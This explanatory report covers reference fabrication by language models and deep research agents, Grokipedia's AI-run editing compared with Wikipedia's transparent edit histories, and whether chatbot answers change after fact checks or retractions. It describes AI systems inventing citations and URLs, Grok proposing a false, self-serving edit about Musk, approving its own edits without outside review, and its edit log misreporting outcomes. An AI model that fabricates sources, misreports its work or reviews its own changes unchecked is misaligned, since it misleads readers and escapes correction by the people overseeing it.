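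The attribution to a real paper is therefore unsupported. A reader who follows the citation cannot learn that the models could not search the web, or that a looser matching rule would cut the top of the range from 57 to 24 percent. Onweller and colleagues use the figure to introduce a study of agents that do search the web.

Other studies report very different ranges. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 40 fields of computer science and found that between 14 and 95 percent of the references were invalid. It compared only titles and required a similarity of at least 0.9 for a match. Such ranges depend heavily on the models, topics and matching rule, so a fabrication rate means little without them.

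### What web search fixes and what it leaves

Search gives a model real pages to cite, so it should remove many fabricated references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) measures how many remain. The study's program requested every web address that ten models and agents had cited in answers to research questions. When an address failed, the program looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Rao and colleagues counted a failed address as hallucinated if it had no archived copy, since a copy would show that the page had once existed.

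Depending on the system, between 5 and 18 percent of the addresses failed, and 3 to 13 percent both failed and had no archived copy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in deep research mode had the highest rate of failed addresses with no archived copy, at 13.3 percent of 11,309 addresses. The rate for OpenAI's deep research agent was 3.5 percent, and most of its dead links were to pages that had since disappeared. For four smaller OpenAI systems, none of the failed addresses had an archived copy, which suggests that the models made up those addresses instead of copying them from search results. All of these systems date from 2025 or earlier.

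Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but gaps in the archive inflate them, because a page that existed but was never archived looks invented. The rates are also not directly comparable to Naser's, because web addresses and bibliographic references can fail in different ways.

In a second test with questions from 32 fields, healthcare was among the fields with the highest failure rates. Of the web addresses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited on healthcare, 17.4 percent failed, compared with 4.0 percent in mathematics. The failure rate on healthcare was 7.1 percent for GPT-5.1 and 5.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures include pages that once existed.

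Some models can correct most of their failed links when they are given a way to test them. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests an address and reports whether it is live, dead or probably invented, and let them correct their own answers. The share of failed addresses fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10 to 20 percent, mostly because sites blocked it or charged for access. A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, ran the program but kept proposing addresses it had already rejected, in some cases through 14 rounds.

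A working link shows only that the page exists. SourceCheckup, a study in *Nature Communications* (April 2025), tested whether the sources models cited supported the medical statements in their answers. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the study found that valid links did not ensure a fully supported answer, even from models that retrieved documents first. Deep research reports have the same weakness.

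The same article also requires that the source suit the reader's purpose, which matters especially in medicine. A real trial in adults can support a sentence about a drug word for word and still be the wrong source for a parent asking about a child's dose. Neither a link checker nor a support check would detect this mismatch.

### Counting fabricated references in published papers

Authors can check what a model gives them, so laboratory rates do not show how many fabricated references reach print. Bad references also existed before language models, through careless copying, and databases have gaps, so a reference that a program cannot find is not necessarily an invention. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, use the earlier errors as a baseline. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, in these steps:

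1. Software extracts the title of each cited work and looks for it in an index built from two large databases. This matches 95.1 percent of references.
2. A language model removes entries that are not academic works, such as news articles, and cleans up badly extracted titles. A second search leaves 1.54 percent unmatched.
3. The program looks up the remaining titles in Google Scholar. Those that it still cannot confirm count as unmatched.
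4. A regression compares the unmatched rate in each later month with the rate before language models came into wide use, which was stable until late 2022. The excess is the estimate of fabricated references.

If 1.0 percent of references were unmatched before and 1.4 percent are now, the estimated share of fabricated references is 0.4 percent. The method does not identify which references are fabricated.

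| Collection | Contents | Fabricated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | peer-reviewed papers, mainly biomedical (10 percent sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

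A preprint is a paper that its authors post before peer review. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would also raise the estimate. But the rise is larger in fields where abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44 across subfields of arXiv) and in individual papers that show such signs, so language models are the most likely main cause. The increase was steepest from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay may reflect the arrival of AI search and research agents that compile citations automatically. If so, search has made each reference less likely to be fabricated but has led people to take more references from models.

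The estimate is probably too low overall, because the method looks only for titles that do not exist. It misses real works cited with wrong details and real works that do not support the claim, which Zhao and colleagues consider the more common problem.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues instead confirmed individual cases. Their software checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and security venues and flagged 2,530. Sixteen people spent about a month checking these by hand and found 739 invalid references in 604 papers. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89 percent from 2020 through 2024 and rose to 1.61 percent in 2025. The rate per reference, about 0.03 percent over the whole period, is far below Zhao's estimates, but most of those years came before the rise, and the venues are selective.

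### Who cites them and who gets the credit

Few papers have mostly invented references. In Zhao's data, the share of arXiv papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Authors probably accept a list of real and invented references from a model and check some of it. Readers therefore cannot protect themselves by avoiding obviously bad papers.

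Rates of fabricated references were highest in the social sciences and computer science, and among single authors and small teams. On arXiv, the last author of a paper with fabricated references had 62 percent fewer earlier publications than the last author of a comparable paper. The gap was 73 percent on SSRN and 27 percent in PubMed Central. These authors have since increased their output more than others, and the gap had largely closed by 2025.

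Fabricated references often name invented authors. When they name real researchers, those researchers have on average 69 percent more publications and 58 percent more citations than those named in comparable genuine references, and they are somewhat more likely to have male names. The genuine references in the same papers show the same pattern, so models may be shifting credit towards prominent researchers through references that readers have no reason to question.

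### How an invention comes to look real

Editors and moderators stop only a minority of fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected and found that the share of fabricated references in them had reached 2.2 percent by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. But they estimate that 78.8 percent of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv passed moderation. In 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and later appeared in journals, 85.3 percent of those references remained in the published version. The highest-impact journals had lower rates, but rates showed no clear trend across the broad middle.

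A survey of researchers by Xu, Qiu and colleagues, with 94 valid responses, helps to explain this. In it, 41.5 percent of authors admitted to pasting in reference entries without checking them, and 76.7 percent of reviewers said they did not examine references thoroughly.

Once a paper with a fabricated reference is online, search tools may list the invented work as a separate entry. Google Scholar creates entries from reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these match no publication. Someone who checks the reference there will find a record, and possibly several papers that cite it. This may already affect their count, because their method accepts a title as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it. Models trained on these papers may also learn the invented titles, which would weaken the test of asking several models.

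Fabricated references have also reached courts and governments. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York court sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Zhao and colleagues cite news reports of fake citations in a US government report on children's health, and of a leading law firm that blamed AI for errors in a court filing in April 2026. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up every case, but few readers of a government report have such a reason to check its references, and no index of policy documents compares with those for scientific papers.

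### New rules and the problem of proof

In 2026, arXiv introduced the strictest new rule among preprint servers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced in May that authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. 404 Media quoted the announcement, whose examples include hallucinated references and a model's comments left in the text. After the ban, authors may post only papers already accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, noted that Dietterich published the rule in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page. In July, CERN Courier (2026) reported the same threshold from arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson. ICLR, a machine learning conference, had already warned its 2026 authors about fabricated citations.

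Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). The tests in *CiteAudit* support that doubt. On 2,889 genuine references and 467 bad ones from real manuscripts, the commercial detector GPTZero caught 72 percent of the bad references but also flagged 47 percent of the genuine ones. GPT-5.2 flagged 48 percent of the genuine references, though it had flagged none in a cleaner, artificial test. The tool Shi and colleagues built caught 95 percent of the bad references and flagged 5 percent of the genuine ones.

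Even that is too many when fabrication is rare. At the 0.39 percent rate that Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv, 10,000 references contain about 39 fabricated ones. A tool with those error rates would catch 37 of them and flag about 510 genuine references, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. The real share of wrong flags would be somewhat lower, since Shi and colleagues also count references with wrong details as bad, and those are more common than fabricated ones. A person would still have to confirm every case before arXiv could ban anyone, and the method used by Zhao and colleagues cannot help because it does not identify individual references.

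The number of papers to check has also grown. Boboris (2026) reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, and that they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October, arXiv tightened its limits on how often authors may submit, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools.

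## Wikipedia and Grokipedia: edit histories and the right to object

When an invented reference gets into a Wikipedia article, a reader can see who added it and when in the public edit history that Wikipedia keeps for every article, and can usually delete it. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, covers many of the same subjects and also cites sources, but its record of changes is much less detailed.

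### How a reader challenges a sentence on Wikipedia

Each time someone saves a change, Wikipedia stores a new version of the article with the date and the editor's account name, or a number if the editor has no account. Old versions keep their own web addresses, and a reader can compare any two to see which words changed. If one editor reverts (undoes) another's change, the software adds an entry to the history and leaves the earlier ones in place. Each article also has a talk page where editors argue about its content, and editors can tag a sentence as disputed or lacking a source.

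Written rules govern these arguments, and *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) summarises the main ones. Under the Verifiability policy, readers must be able to trace information to reliable, published sources. The No Original Research policy bars editors from adding their own unpublished analysis, and a guideline explains how to judge which sources are reliable. Editors also keep a public list, Perennial Sources, that grades 880 often-discussed websites from "generally reliable" down to "blacklisted".

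In the invented case of the Ostrel Dam, a reader who doubts the 40 percent figure can open the article's history and find the edit that lowered it from 60, with its date and author. The talk page contains the two hydrologists' estimate of 15 percent. The policy on original research keeps that estimate out of the article while it exists only on the talk page. Once a journal has published it, the reader can add it with a footnote. If another editor reverts the addition, both sides can argue on the talk page, ask other editors to weigh in, and appeal.

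The process is slow and does not suit everyone. Wikipedia lets only experienced editors change some of its most disputed articles, and its conflict-of-interest policy discourages people from editing articles about themselves. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) writes that his Wikipedia article has no errors but dwells on trivial events and lacks any criticism of his work, and that he has not edited it because of the policy. Mehdizadeh and colleagues also note that most editors are men, that some regions and languages get far more coverage than others, and that some people edit for undisclosed pay.

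### What an answer engine keeps when it cites Wikipedia

An engine that cites Wikipedia normally gives the article's name and a link but, as in the dam example, omits the footnote, the tag, the history and the talk page. The link usually opens the current article, which may differ from the version the engine used. If an editor changes the dam figure to 15 percent on Tuesday, a person who asked on Monday and follows the link after the edit will find a page that contradicts the answer. The article's history would show the change, but the answer gives no date to look up. An engine could avoid this by linking to the stored version it used.

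Even so, a plain link to Wikipedia helps readers contest a claim more than a link to most other pages does, because the full record of edits and discussion is a click or two from the article. Answer engines also cite Grokipedia, and readers see a site's name with either citation.

### How Grokipedia started

xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Musk had explained the method a month earlier. According to Fortune (2025), Grok would examine a source such as a Wikipedia page, decide what was true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrite the page accordingly. Articles carry the label "fact-checked by Grok" and state how many weeks ago the check took place, as Lakmusz's *Elon Musk's latest move* (2026) describes.

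For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly the entire site, in the first days after its launch. A footer on 56 percent of them credited Wikipedia, whose Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and adapt its text if they give credit. They used software to compare the meaning of passages in each article with those in its Wikipedia counterpart. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, articles with the footer averaged 0.90 and those without it averaged 0.77. Some uncredited articles were also copies. The entry on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India repeated Wikipedia's text word for word, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

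At launch, only the credited articles had a public log of the changes Grok had made to Wikipedia's text. The articles that Grok had changed most therefore had no such log.

Readers could suggest corrections to Grokipedia almost from the start. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,116 edits proposed by 4,506 people between launch day and 24 November. Version 0.2, released that month, opened the feature to anyone, Hart reported in The Verge (*Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*), though users must register first. By March 2026 the site had more than six million articles.

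To request a change on Grokipedia, a reader selects a passage and submits a suggestion. Grok reviews it and writes a reason for its decision. A log on the article's page shows whether the suggestion is in review, approved, rejected or implemented. Grokipedia has no talk page where other readers could respond, and the reader can't appeal to anyone else. The researcher Renée DiResta found that her entry repeated a false claim that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets. She writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that she told the chatbot and the correction appeared about two weeks later.

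### Grok reviewing its own suggestions

By early 2026, Grok had replaced readers as the main source of suggested edits to Grokipedia. The Tow Center's analysis of the edit log, published in February as CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), found that Grok's suggestions had jumped in December and now made up more than three-quarters of the total. Grok approved two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 percent of those from people.

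The similar rates suggest that Grok did not favour its own suggestions, but they don't show that its decisions were right. A model that produces a false claim when it proposes an edit may well accept the claim when it reviews the edit. On 31 January, the day after the US government released a batch of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him. The new batch mentioned Musk several times.

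In another case Grok did reject its own proposal, which was to add to the entry on Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host. Its stated reason was that the addition would "dilute focus on notable events". Wikipedia editors make similar judgements, but other editors can see the argument and join in. xAI did not comment. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-wrote the study of Grokipedia's sources, told the Tow Center that he would not trust Grok alone with any kind of fact-checking.

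### The halt of April 2026

The review process then stopped without any announcement. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, published by the legal affairs site Lawfare on 5 August 2026, DiResta and Ronald Robertson report noticing suggestions that had been in review for more than six weeks. To check whether Grok was only avoiding sensitive topics, they submitted a plain fact, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. That suggestion also went unanswered, as did identical ones from other readers.

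Grokipedia publishes no ranking of its pages, so DiResta and Robertson built a large sample through the site's search box. They typed in the 10,000 most common words from page titles and collected the popular pages it suggested, more than 300,000 in total. Of these, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, for a total of 225,496 suggestions. DiResta and Robertson found no approval or rejection dated after 24 April. On the entry for ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 suggestions that day and decided none of the later ones. In all, 13,002 suggestions were still in review.

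To check whether Grok was still changing articles without logging it, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the article text. Two automated accounts, "grok" and "Grok Editor", had submitted 57.8 percent of all suggestions, and both had stopped doing so between March and mid-April.

Before the halt, Grok had approved or implemented 76.5 percent of the suggestions labelled as factual updates, which made up 97 percent of all suggestions. DiResta and Robertson take this as evidence that junk had not overwhelmed the system. The label is weak evidence of that because it describes the kind of change, not its quality. The sudden stop across every kind of page is better evidence. More than half of all suggestions came from Grok's own accounts, so the 76.5 percent is not the success rate of human readers.

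Most of the stuck suggestions were probably submitted before the halt. After April, people submitted an average of 216 suggestions a week on the pages studied, or about 3,000 by the end of July. If both figures cover the same pages, roughly 10,000 of the 13,002 stuck suggestions were older than the halt, which is less than 5 percent of all the suggestions in the sample. This backlog could have built up even though the Tow Center measured a median wait of about three minutes in the first months. Grok may have left a small share undecided all along, or the system may have slowed before it stopped.

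### Old approvals that became rejections

DiResta and Robertson also compared the live log with the copy the Tow Center had saved in January and found that many suggestions once listed as accepted now appeared as rejected. They trace the change to 14 March, when Grok seems to have rewritten much of the encyclopedia. Each suggestion is tied to the passage the reader selected. Where the rewrite had altered that passage, the software could no longer find it, so it changed the decision to "rejected" and added the message "Highlighted section not found".

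The articles often kept the corrections. The saved copy shows ten approved suggestions from launch week on the entry for the actress Prunella Scales. Nine now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include the suggested changes. A reader whose correction succeeded would conclude that it had failed. The 76.5 percent approval rate may also be too low if some of the rejections it counts are approvals that the software had relabelled.

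This was probably a software fault rather than an attempt to mislead, but it makes the log unreliable as evidence. A later rewrite on Wikipedia cannot change the entry for an earlier edit. Outsiders could detect the change on Grokipedia only because the Tow Center had kept its own copy. The live feed of edits that the centre used went offline between mid-January and early March, so outsiders can no longer make copies in the same way.

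DiResta had criticised Grokipedia before, but most of the evidence comes from public pages and archives that others can check. She and Robertson could not say whether xAI was preparing a major revision or had given up on the project.

The halt in Grokipedia's edits also affected the AI answer engines that cite it. An analysis by the marketing software company Ahrefs found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems in March, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia. An engine that cited Grokipedia over the summer was linking to text that had not changed since April, and anyone with an error in their Grokipedia biography had no working way to get it corrected at the source.

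### The restart

Grok resumed work on Grokipedia in late September, after a halt of about five months. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported on 30 September that Grok was checking some articles again and processing readers' suggestions. xAI does not appear to have explained the halt, and it is unclear whether Grok has worked through the old queue.

Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, looked at his two entries after the restart, both labeled "fact-checked by Grok." One merged him with a baseball player and manager of the same name who died in 2002, and credited the combined person with managing the Chicago White Sox and later winning a Pulitzer Prize. The other is about him alone and has at least 32 errors in 5,600 words, though by his count only seven seem to be details that Grok made up.

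### Which sources Grokipedia cites

Triedman and Mantzarlis compared the two encyclopedias' citations using Wikipedia's own Perennial Sources list. The figures for controversial topics come partly from a blog post by Mantzarlis that DiResta quotes:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
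| Articles citing a "blacklisted" source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for articles without the Wikipedia credit | 0.9% | 11.7% |
| The same, for controversial topics | 2.0% | 21.7% |

Grokipedia cited the white nationalist forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. These are tiny numbers among tens of millions of citations. Grokipedia's articles were also longer and cited about twice as many sources, which gives each article more chances to include a bad one. But doubling Wikipedia's citations would raise its share of articles with a blacklisted source only from 0.6 to about 1.2 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for Grokipedia.

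A fairer objection is that the list favors Wikipedia because it records the preferences of Wikipedia's editors. To address this, Triedman and Mantzarlis repeated the comparison with ratings that combine several outside assessments of news sites. Wikipedia still did better, but by less. Sites that scored at least 0.6 out of 1 received 27.4 percent of its citations, compared with 21.3 percent of Grokipedia's. Neither the list nor the ratings cover most of the cited sources. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's data, though he did the study independently.

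Some of Grokipedia's citations lead back to Grok. The study found 1,050 links to conversations between X users and the chatbot. The entry on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt cited one that began with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Mehdizadeh and colleagues, who revised their paper in October 2026, found 269 citations to Grokipedia itself in 29 of the 1,000 articles they collected in September. A reader who follows such a citation finds more text from the same model and no independent source.

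Those 1,000 articles are among the most often revised on Wikipedia. The researchers used a language model to sort nearly 600,000 citations by type. Academic works made up about 27 percent of Wikipedia's citations and about 10 percent of Grokipedia's. News reports made up 43.5 percent on Wikipedia, compared with 30.9 percent on Grokipedia. The share of posts, personal blogs and other user-generated content was 4.9 times as high on Grokipedia. Two people checked 200 of the labels and mostly agreed with the model, except on borderline cases, such as opinion versus news. The categories record only the type of source, and a government report or a company's own figures may be the right source for a claim.

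Two of these results seem to contradict the earlier study, which found that Grokipedia cited more sources than Wikipedia and had more academic sites among its 100 most-cited. In the September sample, Grokipedia cited fewer sources per 1,000 words than Wikipedia (21.8 against 34.0). The most-revised Wikipedia articles are unusually well referenced, which would explain much of the difference in number. The result for academic sources depends on how one counts books. About a tenth of Wikipedia's citations in the sample link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive. A count by website puts these under a general portal, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the books themselves, most often as academic.

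### Grok rewrote the disputed pages most

Hadad and colleagues studied which Wikipedia pages xAI chose for the first version of Grokipedia and which of those Grok rewrote. They used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of each outcome changed with a page's views, number of references, and recent edits and reverts, holding the other features constant. Reverts are a common measure of dispute because each one means that an editor rejected someone else's change.

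The estimated probability of inclusion was 0.83 for the most viewed group of pages and 0.005 for the least viewed. But among the included pages, Grok was more likely to leave the popular ones unchanged. The strongest predictor of rewriting was the number of references, and pages with more recent edits and reverts were also rewritten more often.

The study counts a page as rewritten if it lacks the footer crediting Wikipedia, which is a rough test, as the power station entry shows. However, the study by Triedman and Mantzarlis supports the finding with a separate measure. On 2,056 topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial, the two encyclopedias' text was less similar than elsewhere (0.73 against 0.82), and 93 percent of the Grokipedia articles lacked the footer, compared with 44 percent overall.

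Wikipedia's record is most useful on heavily referenced and disputed pages, where editors have argued over the wording for years. Grokipedia rewrote many of these pages, and its new text has no such history. A reader can still open the Wikipedia article and its talk page, but the discussions there are about Wikipedia's wording, not Grokipedia's.

Hadad and colleagues mapped who does what to whom in 395 popular articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, and found largely the same patterns in Wikipedia and Grokipedia. The differences were mostly in tone and concerned a limited number of pages. Grokipedia's introductions praised some figures, including Donald Trump, Marco Rubio and the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones, more than Wikipedia's did and dwelt less on controversy.

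### The case for Grokipedia

Musk calls Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda" and has promised that Grokipedia will offer the whole truth. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and became one of its leading critics, has more specific complaints. DiResta reports that he argues Wikipedia has a "globalist, academic, secular, progressive" outlook, and that partisan bias explains why its editors accept CNN and *The Washington Post* but avoid *The Federalist* and *The Epoch Times*. He wants Wikipedia to drop its source blacklists and allow parallel articles that declare their point of view. If he is right, the comparison based on Perennial Sources partly measures how far Grokipedia departs from a biased list.

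Some people also found that Grokipedia treated them better. The New York Sun's *Grokipedia Is Misunderstood* reports that Alana Newhouse, the founder of *Tablet* magazine, complained that Wikipedia would not link to *Tablet* articles even on its page about the magazine, while Grokipedia did. The economist Bryan Caplan found his entry accurate and was surprised by the anecdotes it included. The Sun argues that volunteer moderators also engage in groupthink, and that a model can find information most people have forgotten. Adair agrees on the last point and thinks Wikipedia's editors could use AI to find overlooked details and balance articles that need it.

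Automated review is also fast. The median wait is three minutes and the decision comes with a written reason, while a newcomer on a talk page may wait days for an answer or lose to editors who know the rules better. People who would never argue with strangers may be willing to fill in a form. In the Lawfare sample, though, thirteen people submitted 42.6 percent of the human suggestions, and more than half of contributors made only one.

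The same defenders concede much of the criticism. The Sun writes that xAI's instructions to Grok have tilted its answers towards Musk's views, and that its errors will be harder to correct than Wikipedia's. In *Grokipedia*, his review of the first version, Sanger traced several errors to bad sources that Grok had not questioned. The five months without updates undermine the Sun's expectation that Grokipedia would keep Grok more up to date than rival chatbots.

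Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's other founder, has called Musk's claims about it "factually incorrect", according to Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out*. DiResta's reply is stronger on contestability and holds even if Wikipedia is biased. Wikipedia's rules on sources are public, and critics can quote the list they object to and argue for changing it. xAI has not published how Grok chooses its sources, so a reader who suspects bias has to infer it from the finished articles, as the academic studies did.

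### Wikimedia's requests for credit and visitors

In slides for a meeting of internet engineers, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, asked companies that reuse its content to cite its source links, follow its branding guidelines and help pay for its servers in proportion to their use. It complained of crawlers that strain those servers, give no credit and disguise their identity. Wikipedia's licence already requires credit, yet Triedman and Mantzarlis found only 445 citations to Wikimedia's sites among the tens of millions in the first version of Grokipedia, not counting the footers.

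The foundation worries most that people who read Wikipedia's content elsewhere never see that they can edit it. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes its warning that if visits fall, "fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content" and fewer people may donate. The foundation noticed the decline after investigating a surge of traffic from Brazil in May 2025, which turned out to be bots posing as people. After improving its bot detection, it found that human visits had fallen by about 8 percent, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), an essay by a former chair of the foundation's board, reports that page views have fallen 9 percent since 2016, while the internet grew by 83 percent.

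Neither figure separates the effect of AI from other causes. The foundation also blames social media, and Henner's comparison starts six years before ChatGPT. Fewer visits could plausibly lead to fewer editors, because editors start out as readers, but these figures do not measure that. In a study summarised by Mehdizadeh and colleagues, however, Leung and Strumpf followed 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies and found that those with a Grokipedia counterpart later gained views and human edits. But Grokipedia is small, with about 6.7 million visits in June 2026, and it does not stand between Wikipedia and its readers as a search engine's summary does.

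The credit that Wikimedia asks for would help only if it brought people to the article, where they can see the tags, history and talk page. Some Gemini answers in the broadcasters' study named Wikipedia without linking to it, which gave readers no direct route to any of these. The British attribution rule seems broad enough to protect Wikipedia as a publisher, but only in Google's search features.

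## Corrections and complaints: whether a challenged claim changes in the answer

When an editor corrects a Wikipedia article, everyone who opens the page sees the new text immediately. An answer engine may keep repeating the old claim for a day, a year or indefinitely, depending on where it got the claim.

### Three places where an error can persist

The error may be on a source page. Suppose the online encyclopedia corrects its figure for the invented Ostrel Dam from 40 percent to 15. The dam company's report and any site that copied the old article still contain the 40 percent figure, and an engine that retrieves one of them will repeat it.

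The error may also be in the search index or cache, the stored copy of the web from which an engine retrieves passages. That copy changes only when a crawler revisits the page and the software reprocesses the text. This can happen within hours for a busy news site but take far longer for an obscure page.

The error may also be in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. Nobody can edit a sentence there as they could on a web page. The developer can train the model further or add a filter that blocks certain questions or answers. Otherwise the claim stays until a new model replaces the old one, and the new model may learn it again from old copies of the page. Web search can hide the error by giving the model a correct page to work from, but Wallat and colleagues found that a model may cite a page it did not rely on.

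An engine can also create a false statement itself by misreading or merging accurate pages it has retrieved, and the person concerned then has no page to correct. Grok may have combined Adair with a baseball manager of the same name in this way.

### Chatbots before and after a fact check

The fact-checking charity Full Fact tested whether publishing a correction changes what chatbots answer. Its staff asked chatbots about fake images, miscaptioned videos and false political claims before and after its fact checks appeared. Its August report (Full Fact, 2026) lists more than 35 mistakes from before the fact checks and seven from afterwards. The systems that made them include ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Google's Gemini.

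| False claim | Wrong before the fact check | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission is real | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok, ChatGPT | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| A video of a September 2025 march shows one in May 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| A fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant is real | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok, ChatGPT | Grok |
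| A fake picture of a moon crater with Earth behind it is real | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT | none |
| An AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest is real | Grok | Grok |

ChatGPT made no mistakes on the second list. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model on the lists, made two. In one, it erred in the opposite direction by repeatedly dismissing genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

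Grok replaced one mistake with another. Before the fact check, it wrongly claimed that Zohran Mamdani had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". Afterwards it denied that he was mayor of New York. The second mistake looks like an error in the weights, because a model trained before he took office in January 2026 would not have learned this.

The fall from more than 35 mistakes to seven is large, but the fact checks may not have caused all of it. Other outlets often debunk the same material, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently on another day. A comparison with false claims that nobody had checked would separate these causes. Most of the items were pictures and videos, which a chatbot has to match to an article about them before it can benefit from a fact check. This is probably harder than matching a written claim.

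For its newer benchmark, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. No chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But Full Fact reports a related weakness with official information, which is that chatbots sometimes stated an old policy or figure as if it still applied, even though the source was already correct.

Chatbots do find fact checks that have been online for some time. In Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, chatbots assessing claims that PolitiFact had already rated cited PolitiFact more often than any other source. Most of the claims were older than the test, so PolitiFact's verdicts had had time to enter search indexes and perhaps training data. As the title suggests, the chatbots still struggled, and did better with evidence the researchers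 had selected.

### Papers that journals have retracted

Retraction is the most formal correction in science. The journal withdraws the paper, publishes a notice and usually marks the title, but the original text often remains available in archives and on other sites. Researchers have used retracted papers to test what models retain from training and what research tools retrieve.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested the memory of three models without web access. Thelwall gave them the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online, and asked whether each had been retracted. Journals had withdrawn all of the papers at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18 percent), Google's Gemma 3 recognised 25 and DeepSeek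 R1 recognised 19. The models tended to recognise the same papers, so they had learned of some retractions in training. For 125 of the papers, none of the models recognised the retraction.

Even when a model correctly reported that a paper had been retracted, its explanation was usually wrong. Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, a reason that does not appear in the journal's notice. Of about 49,000 usable answers about papers in good standing, 55 wrongly reported a retraction. One included a full notice with a made-up journal reference and an allegation of plagiarism.

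Thelwall's control sample of supposedly sound papers mistakenly included three that had been retracted, with titles beginning "RETRACTED:". The models recognised the retraction in eight of nine attempts. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that models can use a correction in the text they receive but seldom recall one from memory.

In earlier work, Thelwall's group found the same weakness in a commercial model, GPT-4o mini. They had it assess the quality of 217 papers that had been retracted or had received another editorial notice, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the problems, according to Library Learning Space's *Study finds the chatbot doesn't acknowledge concerns with problematic studies* (2025). The researchers also asked whether specific claims from retracted papers were true. ChatGPT judged them likely to be true, partly true or consistent with research almost two-thirds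 of the time, and called 1 percent false, according to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*.

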